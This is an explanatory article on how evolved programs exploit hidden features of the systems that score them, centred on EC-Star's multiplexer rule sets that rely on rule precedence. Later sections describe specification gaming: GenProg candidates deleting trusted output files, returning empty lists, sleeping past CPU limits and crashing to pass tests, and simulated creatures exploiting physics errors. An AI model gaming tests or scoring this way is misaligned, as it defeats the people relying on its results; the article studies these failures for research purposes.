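# How evolved programs use the order of evaluation and other hidden features of the system that scores them

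## What did the multiplexer experiment find?

Genetic programming searches for computer programs by breeding them. It starts with a population of candidate programs, many of them random, runs each one, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by altering the survivors or combining parts of them. It then repeats the cycle, often for many generations. The search ranks candidates by a fitness score, which it usually gets by running each program on fitness cases, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs. The evaluator is everything that runs and scores a program: the interpreter, the test data, the scoring code and the hardware.

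The person who sets up such a search writes the scoring code but not the programs, and a program can meet the literal objective without doing what that person intended. Researchers call this specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example from the work of Karl Sims, who scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

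A program can also have a hidden dependence on its evaluator, meaning that it relies on a feature of the evaluator that its text does not state. For example, the text may leave out something the task requires, which the evaluator then supplies on every run. This need not involve gaming, since the program may do exactly what its designer wanted. One of the clearest cases comes from a test of a genetic programming system called EC-Star on the multiplexer problem, a standard exercise.

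### The multiplexer problem

A multiplexer is a switch that outputs the value of one of its data bits, and its address bits select which one. With *k* address bits there are 2^*k* data bits, so the whole input has *k* + 2^*k* bits. The 11-input version has three address bits and eight data bits. If the address is 110, which is binary for 6, the correct output is the value of data bit 6, whatever the other seven data bits are.

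Eleven bits allow 2,048 different inputs and 2^2048 (roughly 10^616) possible functions on those inputs. The problem is a convenient benchmark because a search cannot enumerate that many functions, but a computer can check a finished answer on every input in a moment.

Hormoz Shahrzad and Babak Hodjat, both then at Sentient Technologies, described EC-Star's results on the problem in a chapter of *Genetic Programming Theory and Practice XII*, edited by Riolo, Worzel and Kotanchek (2015). They encoded the task so that each rule names a data bit instead of answering 0 or 1. A rule might read "if the address is 010, choose data bit 2". The evaluator looks up the value of the chosen bit and adds a point if it matches the correct output.

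In Shahrzad and Hodjat's worked examples, the rule for address 010 earns 256 points out of 2,048 on its own, because one input in eight has that address and the rule is right on all of them. A much vaguer rule, "if the lowest address bit is 0, choose data bit 0", earns 640. It applies to 1,024 inputs, of which 256 have the address 000. On the other 768 it picks the wrong bit, but that bit has the right value half of the time. When Shahrzad and Hodjat changed the scheme to subtract two points for each wrong answer, the vague rule's score dropped to −128. In runs with a population of 200, the same change cut the number of candidates that the search had to process from more than 3.25 million to about 160,000.

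### How EC-Star searches

*EC-Star*, a 2013 chapter by O'Reilly, Wagy and Hodjat, describes the system as a hub with spokes. Each spoke ends in an "Evolution Engine", a program that breeds its own population of candidates on a machine with processing time to spare. The engines exchange nothing directly. They send their best candidates to the hub, which stores them and sends some to other engines for more testing and breeding. The designers had financial data in mind, and an early use of the system was to evolve rules for buying, selling or holding stocks.

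Each candidate in EC-Star is a rule set, which is a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, give this output". A rule has one or more conditions and applies only when all of them hold. The candidate also carries its fitness score and an age, which in EC-Star means the amount of data it has been tested on, not the number of generations it has survived.

Age matters because the system scores candidates on part of the data at a time. A new candidate is tested on a small batch of fitness cases, and the hub compares it only with others of similar age. Weak candidates drop out before they use much computing time, while better ones move up through layers of increasing age and are tested on more cases in each. Shahrzad and Hodjat measured what this saves on the 11-input multiplexer. Without layers, and with a population of 4,000 tested on all 2,048 inputs, all ten runs reached a perfect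 score after an average of 28 generations, or 112,000 fully tested candidates. One run with layers 32 cases apart took 177 generations and went through more than 700,000 candidates, but the total work equalled about 11,000 full tests.

Partial scoring risks favoring a candidate that does well on the cases it was tested on but fails on others. EC-Star drew its cases at random, so even a candidate tested on 1,024 cases had probably seen some of them twice. Shahrzad and Hodjat therefore set the top layer at 4,096 cases, double the number that exist, and ran the winners on all 2,048 inputs as a final check. All the winners passed. They later solved the 20-input multiplexer in under four hours with 56 engines and the 37-input version in less than a week. *Solving Hard Problems with Evolutionary Computation*, a web page on later research connected with EC-Star, reports that the system's largest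 deployment, a 2015 search for stock-trading programs, involved 2 million processors and 40 trillion candidates. It also reports that EC-Star solved the 70-input multiplexer. The page doesn't include the measurements behind these figures.

The way EC-Star chooses between conflicting rules turns out to be decisive. When it runs a rule set on an input, several rules may apply at once, and they may disagree. O'Reilly and colleagues have the engine gather every applicable rule into a "match set" and then select one to determine the whole program's output. They did not fix the selection method, but suggested picking a rule at random or favouring the one that had applied most often in the past. They remarked that the method would strongly affect what the system could evolve, and left the comparison of methods to future work.

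### Hodjat's account

The story appears in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers asked researchers on several mailing lists for first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. They received 90 submissions, printed 32 anecdotes, and made the contributors, including Hodjat, co-authors.

According to the collection, Hodjat set EC-Star the multiplexer problem to test the platform. The search returned rule sets that scored perfectly but seemed to have "too few rules to correctly perform the task". The team suspected that the search had found a flaw in the scoring, which was reasonable, especially since EC-Star scores candidates on samples. So they ran one of the tiny rule sets on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation.

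The program passed every case, which puzzled the team even more because it still seemed too small to be correct. When they read the code, they found that EC-Star's logic engine evaluated rules in a particular order. The evolved programs relied on that order, so later rules did not have to repeat what the engine had already established. Lehman and colleagues use the term "implicit conditions" for conditions that govern when a rule acts but come from the evaluator and are not written in the rule. They class the result as an unexpected but valid solution, separate from cases of misspecified scores and exploited bugs.

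The complete test ruled out the team's hypothesis and showed that the program gave correct answers when this engine ran it. The test could not have shown why the answers were correct, because it used the same engine, with the same order of evaluation.

The account is thin evidence. It is a single paragraph, written some time after the event by people who took part in it. It omits the rule set, the number of rules, the order in which the engine tried them and the size of the multiplexer. Testing every input would have been easy for the 11-input version and practical for the 20-input one, which has about a million cases. The organisers describe their collection as fact-checked, but a reader cannot repeat the check from what they printed. The 2013 description of EC-Star does not help either, because it leaves the method of election open.

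### The rule set that Shahrzad and Hodjat published

The 2015 chapter gives many of the details missing from the anecdote. It is the only work in Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Babak Hodjat* with "multiplexer" in its title, so it is the natural place to look for them. Shahrzad and Hodjat print a complete evolved solution to the 11-input problem, the smallest perfect one in its population after 42 generations, and state the order of evaluation.

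Disagreements between rules can be settled in several ways, such as taking the first rule that applies, taking the last, choosing at random, or going with the majority. By default, EC-Star used the rule with the most certain output. Multiplexer rules have no degrees of certainty, so every disagreement ended in a tie. The engine broke ties in favor of the lower-numbered output, so a rule that chooses data bit 0 takes precedence over one that chooses data bit 1, and so on up to 7. The table lists the evolved rules in that order, with the address bits numbered 2, 1 and 0 from left to right.

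| Data bit chosen | Address of that bit | Conditions in the evolved rule | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | bit 2 is 0, bit 1 is 0, bit 0 is 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 001 | bit 2 is 0, bit 1 is 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | bit 2 is 0, bit 0 is 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 011 | bit 2 is 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | bit 1 is 0, bit 0 is 0 (each written twice) | 4 |
| 5 | 101 | bit 1 is 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | bit 0 is 0 | 1 |
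| 7 | 111 | bit 2 is 1 | 1 |

The eight rules contain 15 conditions, two of which are repeats. They would need 24 if every rule specified its full address, but only the rule for data bit 0 does. The rule for data bit 3 would match half of all inputs on its own, and it gives correct answers only because the engine tries the rules for bits 0, 1 and 2 first.

The claim that the program relied partly on the order of evaluation can be checked by hand, unlike the anecdote, which rests on recollection. None of the rules tests a data bit, so the eight possible addresses cover all 2,048 inputs, and applying the rules in the stated order gives the right data bit for each address. Shahrzad and Hodjat also say that the system depended on the election method to shorten the rule set, and they compare the set's brevity to that of a Hamming code, a compact scheme for correcting errors in transmitted data.

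It is less certain that this is the rule set in Hodjat's story. Shahrzad and Hodjat report no puzzling result, suspected bug or search through the code. They present the dependence on order as a known property of the system, which would fit an earlier discovery but does not prove one. The solution in the story also has too few *rules*, whereas the published one is short of *conditions*. No perfect solution in the chapter's encoding could have fewer than eight rules. When the addressed data bit is 1 and the other seven are 0, only a rule that chooses the addressed bit can give the right answer. This is true for each of the eight data bits, so each needs its own rule. The published rule set has exactly eight, so nobody who expected one rule per data bit would have thought it had impossibly few.

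Perhaps the most likely explanation is that "rules" in the anecdote loosely means the total amount of logic in the program. The anecdote may instead describe a different run with a different encoding, for example one in which rules output 0 or 1 directly.

The word "order" is also ambiguous. In the 2015 experiments, precedence followed the number of the output, so shuffling the list of rules would not change what the program did. The chapter itself prints the rules in a different order from their precedence, beginning with the rule for data bit 3. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) describes a later system for evolving rule sets in which position in the list does matter. That system evaluates rules from the top, in some applications carries out only the first action whose conditions hold, and adds a default rule at the end for inputs that no other rule covers. Its mutations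 can also move rules up or down the list. Either arrangement would fit the phrase "rule evaluation order" in Hodjat's account, but only precedence by output number has a published multiplexer solution.

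## How can the order in which rules are tried do part of the work?

Some engines run a rule set in first-match order. The engine tries the rules in a fixed sequence, stops at the first one whose conditions hold, and returns that rule's output. It never reaches the rules further down. A rule therefore acts only if its own conditions hold and every rule ahead of it has failed. If *c*ᵢ stands for the conditions written in rule *i*, that rule decides the output exactly when this holds:

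*c*ᵢ and not *c*₁ and not *c*₂ … and not *c*ᵢ₋₁

Everything after *c*ᵢ is an implicit condition. The earlier rules appear in the text, but the instruction to negate their conditions is in the engine. Rule 1 has no implicit conditions, so it must be correct as written, while rule 10 has nine implicit negations.

The formula also fits the published EC-Star solution, once its rules are numbered by precedence. It does not fit an engine that picks at random among the rules that apply, which O'Reilly and colleagues suggested as one option. A rule set run that way is reliable only if every rule that applies to an input gives the right answer, so each rule must contain all the conditions it needs, with none left for another rule to supply.

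### A small multiplexer, worked through

The 6-input multiplexer is small enough to show the whole effect. It has two address bits, a1 and a0, and four data bits, d0 to d3. The example below is constructed, not found by a search, and its rules output 0 or 1 directly instead of naming a data bit.

Suppose first that every rule must be correct on its own. A typical rule would be "if a1 is 1, a0 is 1 and d3 is 0, output 0". Each rule needs three conditions, one for each of the two address bits and one for the selected data bit. There are four addresses and two possible values of the selected bit, so the full set has eight rules and 24 conditions.

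Six entries with 11 conditions in total do the same job when they are tried in order and the first one that matches decides. The table also shows how each entry would perform if it decided every one of the 64 inputs that meets its written conditions.

| Entry | Written conditions | Output | Inputs that meet them | Correct on | Inputs the entry decides in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 is 1, a0 is 1, d3 is 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
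| 2 | a1 is 1, a0 is 0, d2 is 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | a1 is 1 | 1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | a0 is 1, d1 is 0 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | a0 is 0, d0 is 0 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | none | 1 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

Address 11, for example, selects d3. If d3 is 0, entry 1 gives 0. If d3 is 1, entry 1 fails, entry 2 fails because a0 is not 0, and entry 3 gives 1.

Address 10 selects d2. Entry 1 fails because a0 is 0. If d2 is 0, entry 2 gives 0, and otherwise entry 3 gives 1.

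For address 01, which selects d1, the first three entries fail because they require a1 to be 1. Entry 4 gives 0 if d1 is 0. If d1 is 1, entry 4 fails, entry 5 fails because it requires a0 to be 0, and the engine moves on to entry 6, which gives 1.

Address 00 selects d0. Entries 1 to 4 fail. Entry 5 gives 0 if d0 is 0; otherwise, entry 6 gives 1.

Entry 3 looks wrong. It appears to give 1 whenever a1 is 1, whatever the data bits are, and on its own it would be right on only half of its 32 inputs. The formula shows what it means in its place:

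a1 is 1, and not (a1 is 1, a0 is 1, d3 is 0), and not (a1 is 1, a0 is 0, d2 is 0)

Since a1 is already 1, the first negation requires d3 to be 1 if a0 is 1, and the second requires d2 to be 1 if a0 is 0. Together they require the selected bit to be 1. Entry 3 therefore means "a1 is 1 and the selected bit is 1", and it is never wrong in the list.

Writing the implicit conditions back in recovers the original eight rules. Entries 3 and 6 each split into two three-condition rules, and entries 4 and 5 each gain the condition that a1 is 0. These changes raise the total number of conditions from 11 to 24.

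### Decision lists

Computer scientists have long used the order of rules on purpose. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list as a sequence of pairs, each with a set of conditions and an output of 0 or 1. The first pair whose conditions hold decides the output, and the last pair's conditions always hold. He described such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions early in the list and the general patterns late. The order of evaluation is part of the definition, so it is not hidden from anyone who knows what a decision list is.

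Rivest also gave a procedure for building a list from examples, which shows why later entries can be so short. The procedure looks for any set of conditions, up to a chosen size, for which all the matching examples have the same answer. It adds those conditions and their answer as the next entry, deletes the matching examples, and repeats with the rest. Each new entry therefore has to be right only for the examples that remain. With all 64 inputs of the small multiplexer as examples, entries 1 and 2 remove the 16 cases in which a1 is 1 and the answer is 0. Every remaining case with a1 equal to 1 has the answer 1, so entry 3 needs only the condition "a1 is 1".

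Order also lets rules of a given size express more. There are two standard ways to write a logical function without it. One joins groups of conditions with OR, where all the conditions in a group must hold. The other joins groups with AND, where one condition in each group is enough. Rivest's result is that, if no group may have more than *k* conditions, decision lists can express every function that either form can, and some that neither can. (This holds when *k* is at least 1 and smaller than the number of variables, and there are at least three variables.)

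Rivest's example for *k* = 1 outputs 0 if x1 holds; otherwise 1 if x2 holds; otherwise 1 if x3 holds; and otherwise 0. The list computes "not x1, and either x2 or x3" with one condition per entry. Neither a plain OR nor a plain AND of single conditions can compute that function. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found that one step in Rivest's proof was false, but proved a stronger theorem that implies his result.

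A decision list has extra power because changing the order of its rules can change the result, whereas AND and OR give the same result whatever order their parts are written in.

Rivest noted that finding the shortest decision list consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. His greedy procedure finds a consistent list whenever one exists with entries of the permitted size, but not necessarily the shortest. It can therefore be very hard to check someone's judgment that an evolved program has too few rules.

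### Default rules

The last rule in a decision list is a default, which applies only to inputs that no earlier rule matched. If it were applied to every input, the default "output 1" would be correct on half of the multiplexer's inputs.

Learning classifier systems are programs that learn sets of if-then rules, usually by evolutionary search. Early researchers in the field were strongly interested in default hierarchies, which are sets of rules in which specific exceptions override general defaults. *XCS-DH*, a paper on evolving such hierarchies, gives the example that all dogs are friendly except the neighbour's. Researchers gave up the approach because of credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each rule contributed to the overall result. XCS, the most popular learning classifier system, does not support default hierarchies because it requires every rule to be accurate. Entry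 3 of the multiplexer list is a poor rule by that standard, since it does no better than a coin toss, although the list as a whole gets all 64 inputs right. *XCS-DH* describes a modification that lets XCS evolve minimal default hierarchies.

The difficulty is smaller in the Pittsburgh approach, where each candidate is a complete rule set with one fitness score. A general rule that depends on the other rules in its set can survive because the search never scores it separately. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz (2007) studied one such system, GAssist, in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*. GAssist tries the rules in a set in order and applies the first one that matches.

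They used the 11-input multiplexer to show how much a default rule can shorten a solution. With rules that output 0 or 1, an unordered solution has 16 rules of four conditions each. An ordered solution needs only the eight rules that output 0, plus a default rule that outputs 1, which reduces the total from 16 rules to nine and from 64 conditions to 32. With this encoding, a perfect solution could also seem to have too few rules, as in Hodjat's story, and not just too few conditions.

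The same design would solve the 6-input version with five entries and 12 conditions, one fewer entry and one more condition than the list in the table.

Nothing in the original GAssist required a default rule, but the search often produced one. Bacardit and colleagues ran it 150 times on each of 15 classification datasets, and the share of runs that ended with a default rule ranged from 19% on one dataset to 96% on another. These counts support, better than a single anecdote could, the claim that evolved programs pick up implicit conditions when the engine makes them available.

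A default rule did not guarantee better results. In 1,000 runs on a dataset about types of glass, 736 produced a default rule. Their average accuracy on held-out inputs, which the search had never seen, was 67.0%, against 66.3% for the other runs. The choice of default mattered more, with average accuracy ranging from 59.4% to 67.8% depending on which type of glass the rule named.

Bacardit and colleagues then made the default rule a permanent part of every candidate, placed it last, and barred the other rules from predicting the same class. Their most accurate method ran the search once with the most common class as the default and once with the least common, then kept whichever did better on the training data. Average accuracy on held-out tests across the 15 datasets rose from 78.8% to 79.8%, and the gain was statistically significant on four of them. The average number of rules rose from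 5.3 to 6.1, so the large saving on the multiplexer did not carry over to ordinary data. The comparison also understates the effect of having a default at all, because many runs of the original system had already evolved one.

In some older systems, the engine supplied the default answer, and the evolved rules did not include it. Bacardit and colleagues give GABIL and GIL as examples. Every evolved rule in these systems describes positive examples of a concept, and the engine treats anything that no rule matches as negative.

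### Rules that do not depend on their place

First-match order makes the search harder. Crossover, which combines parts of two parent programs, moves rules around, and moving one rule can change the implicit conditions of others. In *Rule-based Genetic Programming*, Weise, Zapf and Geihs (2007) aimed to remove most of this dependence on order.

Their engine runs all the rules in every cycle. Each rule reads the variables' values from the start of the cycle, and the engine applies new values only when the cycle ends. A rule's output therefore can't affect other rules in the same cycle, so most rules can go anywhere in the program. Duplicate rules are also harmless, because they write the same value as the original. Order can matter only when two rules write to the same variable in one cycle, because the outcome then depends on which value the engine keeps.

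Weise and colleagues proposed measuring this robustness by θ, the share of all possible orderings of a program's statements that leave its behavior unchanged. Eight multiplexer rules that are each true on their own have a θ of 1. The six-entry list has a θ of about 0.006, because only four of its 720 orderings work. Entries 1 and 2 can trade places, and so can entries 4 and 5.

They estimated that θ is close to 1 for Pittsburgh-style classifier systems, except where rules concern the same output bits. This exception is large, since all of a multiplexer's rules concern its single output bit, and GAssist, a Pittsburgh-style system, depends on order by design.

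The exception also appears in their results. They evolved programs to coordinate nine simulated computers so that no two used a shared resource at the same time, and the search found programs that always met this requirement in the simulation. One program they print has two rules that set the variable `enter`, which controls whether a computer goes ahead. One rule copies a value from another variable, the other reduces `enter` by 1, and their conditions can hold in the same cycle. The order of these rules can therefore still matter, although buffering made order matter much less overall.

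### Engines that weigh the rules against each other

An engine can also resolve conflicts between rules by giving them different weights, which creates another kind of implicit condition. EVOTER, from Shahrzad and colleagues, uses first-match order only for some tasks, such as predicting blood pressure and playing simple control games. When it recommends medical treatments, each action has a coefficient, and a "hard-max filter" uses the coefficients to select one action.

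Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) built on EVOTER in *NeuroRule*. They trained neural networks on medical data and then evolved rule sets to reproduce the networks' outputs, so that people could inspect the logic. They also use the term "hard-max filter", but in their procedure every rule whose conditions hold adds its coefficient to the total for the class it proposes, and the class with the highest total is chosen. The description of EVOTER does not mention adding coefficients, so the term may refer to two different procedures.

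The difference can change the answer. For example, rule 1 might propose "low" with a coefficient of 0.3, rule 2 "high" with 0.5, and rule 3 "low" with 0.3.

| Rules that apply | First match | Largest single coefficient | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | low | high | high |
| 1, 2 and 3 | low | high | low |

The same three rules make a different program under each method of choosing between them. Under first-match order, rule 2 has the implicit condition "rule 1 does not apply". If the largest single coefficient wins, rule 2 has no implicit condition, because no other rule has a larger coefficient. If coefficients are added up, its implicit condition is "rules 1 and 3 do not both apply". Adding up coefficients makes the order of the list irrelevant, except in ties, but a reader still cannot judge a rule by itself and now has to consider every combination of rules that might apply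 at once.

### What "transparent" can mean

Researchers often choose rule sets because people can read them. *Decision Rules*, a textbook chapter, calls such rules "probably the most interpretable prediction models" if the features make sense, the conditions are short and there are not too many rules. A first-match list can meet all three requirements and still mislead someone who reads one rule at a time.

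Shahrzad and colleagues give a good example, an evolved list of 17 entries that predicts a patient's average arterial pressure over a coming period. A prediction of "low" means 55 mmHg or less, a warning sign of septic shock. Rule 6 predicts "normal" if the current average is below 97.53 mmHg. It covers only patients between 72.75 and 97.53 mmHg, because rule 3 has already predicted "low" for every patient below 72.75 mmHg whom the first two rules did not classify. Used alone, rule 6 would classify a patient at 50 mmHg as normal, a dangerous mistake.

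Three rules in the list can never decide a case. Rule 7 repeats rule 6 with an extra condition and the same output, so any case that fits rule 7 also fits rule 6, which is tried first. Rules 12 and 16 repeat rule 3 in the same way.

To help find idle rules, EVOTER counts how often each rule's conditions hold. Shahrzad and colleagues cut a heart-failure program from 47 entries to 29 by removing the rules whose count was zero. But the counts might not reveal that rules 7, 12 and 16 are idle, because their conditions can hold many times without the rules ever deciding anything.

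The blood-pressure list can still be understood. Emergency-room physicians evaluated its rules and found them meaningful, though Shahrzad and colleagues do not report whether the physicians read the rules singly or in sequence. Anyone who knows that the engine uses first-match order can work out exactly what each entry does. This is easy in a very short list, such as one of EVOTER's solutions for balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has a single rule for pushing left and a default rule for pushing right.

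For that reason, length is a reasonable but imperfect guide to readability. Kodavanti and colleagues measure the complexity of a rule set by counting its written conditions. When they rewarded brevity along with accuracy, the average count fell from about 197 to 10 on one version of a diabetes dataset, and to 1.5 on one version of a breast cancer dataset. Programs that small are surely easier to understand. But by the same measure, the six-entry multiplexer list is less than half as complex as the eight free-standing rules, because the count leaves out the 13 unwritten conditions that a reader has to supply.

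A reader therefore needs both the complete rule set and the engine's method of choosing between rules. Sometimes even a complete printed list is not enough. Shahrzad and colleagues present a seven-entry program for prescribing diabetes drugs as an example of transparency. Its features are mostly yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 and 0. Rule 2 prescribes glyburide if "aged 60 to 70" is at least 1.2 times "aged 10 to 20", which is false only for patients between 10 and 20. Rule 5 prescribes tolazamide if "aged 80 to 90" is at least 2.29 times "newborn admission", which is false only for newborns. Both rules therefore apply to every patient aged 20 or over, but they prescribe different drugs.

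According to the paper, the engine resolves such conflicts in this task with the action coefficients, but the printed program does not include them, so a doctor could read all of it and still not know which drug it would recommend. A domain expert's plain-English version hides the conflict further because it applies rule 5 to newborns, the opposite of what the comparison does.

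## Which other features of an evaluator have evolved programs used?

Evolved programs have come to depend on an evaluator's test data, scoring code, shared files, simulated worlds and opposing programs, as well as on how its engine chooses between rules. Lehman and colleagues describe the best-known software cases, mostly in a paragraph or two each, and the original researchers' papers and lecture slides add some detail.

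### Patterns in the test data

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The experiment at first went wrong, according to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which all three co-authored.

The networks controlled simulated agents that encountered objects such as apples and mushrooms several times in their lives. The agents received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. In each generation the researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so that the search could not build the answers into the networks. They assumed that a network could then do well only by learning which objects were safe.

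The best networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could hardly have been telling the objects apart. Food and poison always arrived in strict alternation, so a network could make the right choice every time by treating each object as the opposite of the last. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order. If food and poison are equally common, the alternation rule is then right only about half the time.

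Much as in Hodjat's story, the clue was that the solution looked too small for its task. In both cases, the missing part came from an order that the researchers had not thought of as information.

Another program in the collection depended on a distance that never changed. Grabowski and her co-workers evolved digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms lost points for stepping off the trail. They could sense whether they were on it and which way to turn, but not where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. One got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. On that description, it would stop in the wrong place on a trail of a different length. Fixed test inputs had a similar effect on Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which came to behave differently when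 those inputs appeared.

### Files shared between candidates

GenProg is a genetic programming system that repairs software. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It then breeds altered copies of the program until one passes every test.

The original GenProg worked on C programs. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), Schulte, Forrest and Weimer extended the method to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. Their search copied, deleted and swapped existing instructions and exchanged sections between candidate programs. A candidate's fitness score was a weighted count of the tests it passed. A typical program came with five tests that it already passed and one that it failed.

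In his 2013 lecture slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described a failure from the work on assembly and machine code. The tests compared a candidate's output file with a file of trusted output. The search found a candidate that deleted the trusted file and output nothing.

In Lehman and colleagues' slightly longer account, many candidates with perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations. The researchers read the programs and saw that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and its peers.

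Neither account explains how a missing file turned into a perfect score, but tests with this flaw are easy to write. For example, a script that counts the differences between two files may report none if it cannot open one of them.

The candidates shared a set of files, so one of them could change the test for the rest, although the designers had assumed that each score would depend only on the candidate being scored. If the researchers had restored the files and run each program separately, the candidate that deleted them might well have earned a perfect score again. The other candidates would have failed, because their scores had depended entirely on that deletion.

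The collection cites the 2010 paper for this incident. The paper does not report it, but does show how it could happen. Schulte and colleagues ran the altered instructions without safety checks, so a candidate could do almost anything on the machine that ran it. Some candidates did not respond to the usual signals to stop. The researchers left two programs out of the experiment because the tests supplied with them did not isolate badly behaved candidates well enough.

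They also ran everything inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates programs from the real one. This protects the real computer, but not target files stored in the same virtual machine as the candidates. In later work on repairing programs with smartphones, Schulte, DiLorenzo and colleagues called sandboxing, or running a program where it can do no harm, "crucial".

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced working repairs in all the GenProg cases they describe, but they do not say exactly how the researchers fixed the test.

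### Gaps in the scoring rules

Other GenProg candidates left the files alone and passed the tests in ways the testers had not considered. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the system on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program output an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The testers had assumed that the output would contain the input numbers. Weimer notes that more tests led to a better repair.

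A test meant to catch infinite loops had a similar gap. It limited each candidate's processor time, on the assumption that a program that never finishes keeps the processor busy. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. A limit on elapsed time, such as the eight seconds that Schulte and colleagues allowed in their experiments, would have caught them.

In a third case, a crash counted as a success. When one program starts another on a Unix system, it gets back a number that combines the second program's exit code with the signal, if any, that killed it. A script that separates the two incorrectly and checks only the exit code can find a zero, which usually means success, even after a crash. Weimer reports that the test code for PHP, a programming language used for websites, and the GenProg code that called it sometimes handled this number inconsistently.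 GenProg then produced a "repair" that always crashed, and the tests recorded a pass. Each piece of code may have been sensible by itself, and Weimer asks who in a company would be responsible for such a failure.

Some tests left out part of what the program was meant to do. One of the first programs GenProg tried to repair was nullhttpd, a small web server with five tests for ordinary tasks such as fetching a page. A fault in how the server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data, allowed attackers to break in remotely. GenProg removed the ability to handle POST requests. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

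Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. An empty program would pass a test that checks only for signs of failure, such as taking more than ten seconds or printing a particular error message.

These questions catch crude gaps, but no finite set of examples describes everything a program should do. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states that it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full, unwritten one. In one of the paper's examples, the difference did no harm. GenProg stopped an attack on OpenLDAP, a directory server, by deleting a faulty loop that checked request tags. This limited the tags to a range of 127, whereas the developers' repair kept the loop. OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions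 behaved the same in practice.

### Errors in simulated physics

Many searches score their candidates in a simulation, which is never exact. Karl Sims, whose falling towers exposed a poor choice of score, ran into another problem when he tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator calculated motion with the Euler method, the simplest option, which treats the speeds and forces at the start of each short time step as constant throughout the step.

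This works well for slow movements and badly for fast ones, as a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows. If *h* is the length of a step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second, each Euler step multiplies the weight's energy by this amount:

1 + (ω*h*)²

The energy of a real frictionless spring would stay constant, so the extra energy is an error in the simulation. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 0.4% in energy per step, and one that bounces ten times a second gains about 39%.

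Fast motion also caused errors in the simulation of Sims's creatures, which were more complicated than a weight on a spring. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims tried to evolve jumping, the creatures used a separate fault in the collision code. Knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way caused an error that threw the creature into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the search found other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

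In a later project, Nick Cheney and his co-workers evolved soft robots made of small cells, and a robot's body could affect how accurately the simulator modeled it. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb. It assumed that bodies with more cells were less stable, so it gave them shorter steps than bodies with fewer cells.

The search produced robots with only a few cells. The simulator's time steps were then so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before it detected a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells upwards, which gave the robot energy that it had not produced. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Raising the minimum size kept the search away from the bodies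 that the simulator handled worst, but did not correct the physics.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brake shows how a numerical error can reward the opposite of what the designer wants. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) set out to evolve many programs for stopping aircraft on a runway, so that a vote among them could mask any one program's mistakes. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program updates the pressure on the drums after every 10 metres of cable.

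The fitness score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program would score zero. The program had to stop the plane within 335 metres, keep the force on the cable or tape at or below 360 kilonewtons, slow the pilot at no more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, and keep the force on the hook within the limits of the aircraft's structure. A simulator calculated all these values.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, say he expected the search to take many generations. Instead, it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the search, so he suspected the simulator. Unlike Hodjat's team, he was right to suspect his evaluator. The programs were braking so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. It then calculated no strain on the plane, the cable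 or the pilot, and gave the program a perfect score.

The exact mechanism is unclear. The collection attributes the zero to a floating-point overflow, saying that numbers too large to store "roll over" to zero. But Feldt's simulator was written in Java, where a floating-point number that grows too large becomes infinite, while whole numbers can roll over. The zero may have come from a conversion between the two, or from a later step in the calculation. The collection also places the landings on an aircraft carrier, though Feldt's paper describes a runway.

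Feldt's published results contain no suspiciously good programs. He ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs in each population and 200 generations in each run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. The best of these 80 programs failed on 392 combinations and the worst on 3,609. He had probably corrected the simulator by then, although he does not mention the overflow in his description of the experiment.

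Feldt warned that the evaluation environment had to be free from errors because it was "a single point of failure" for every program developed in it. Programs evolved in the same faulty simulator may all rely on the fault, so a vote among them offers little protection against it.

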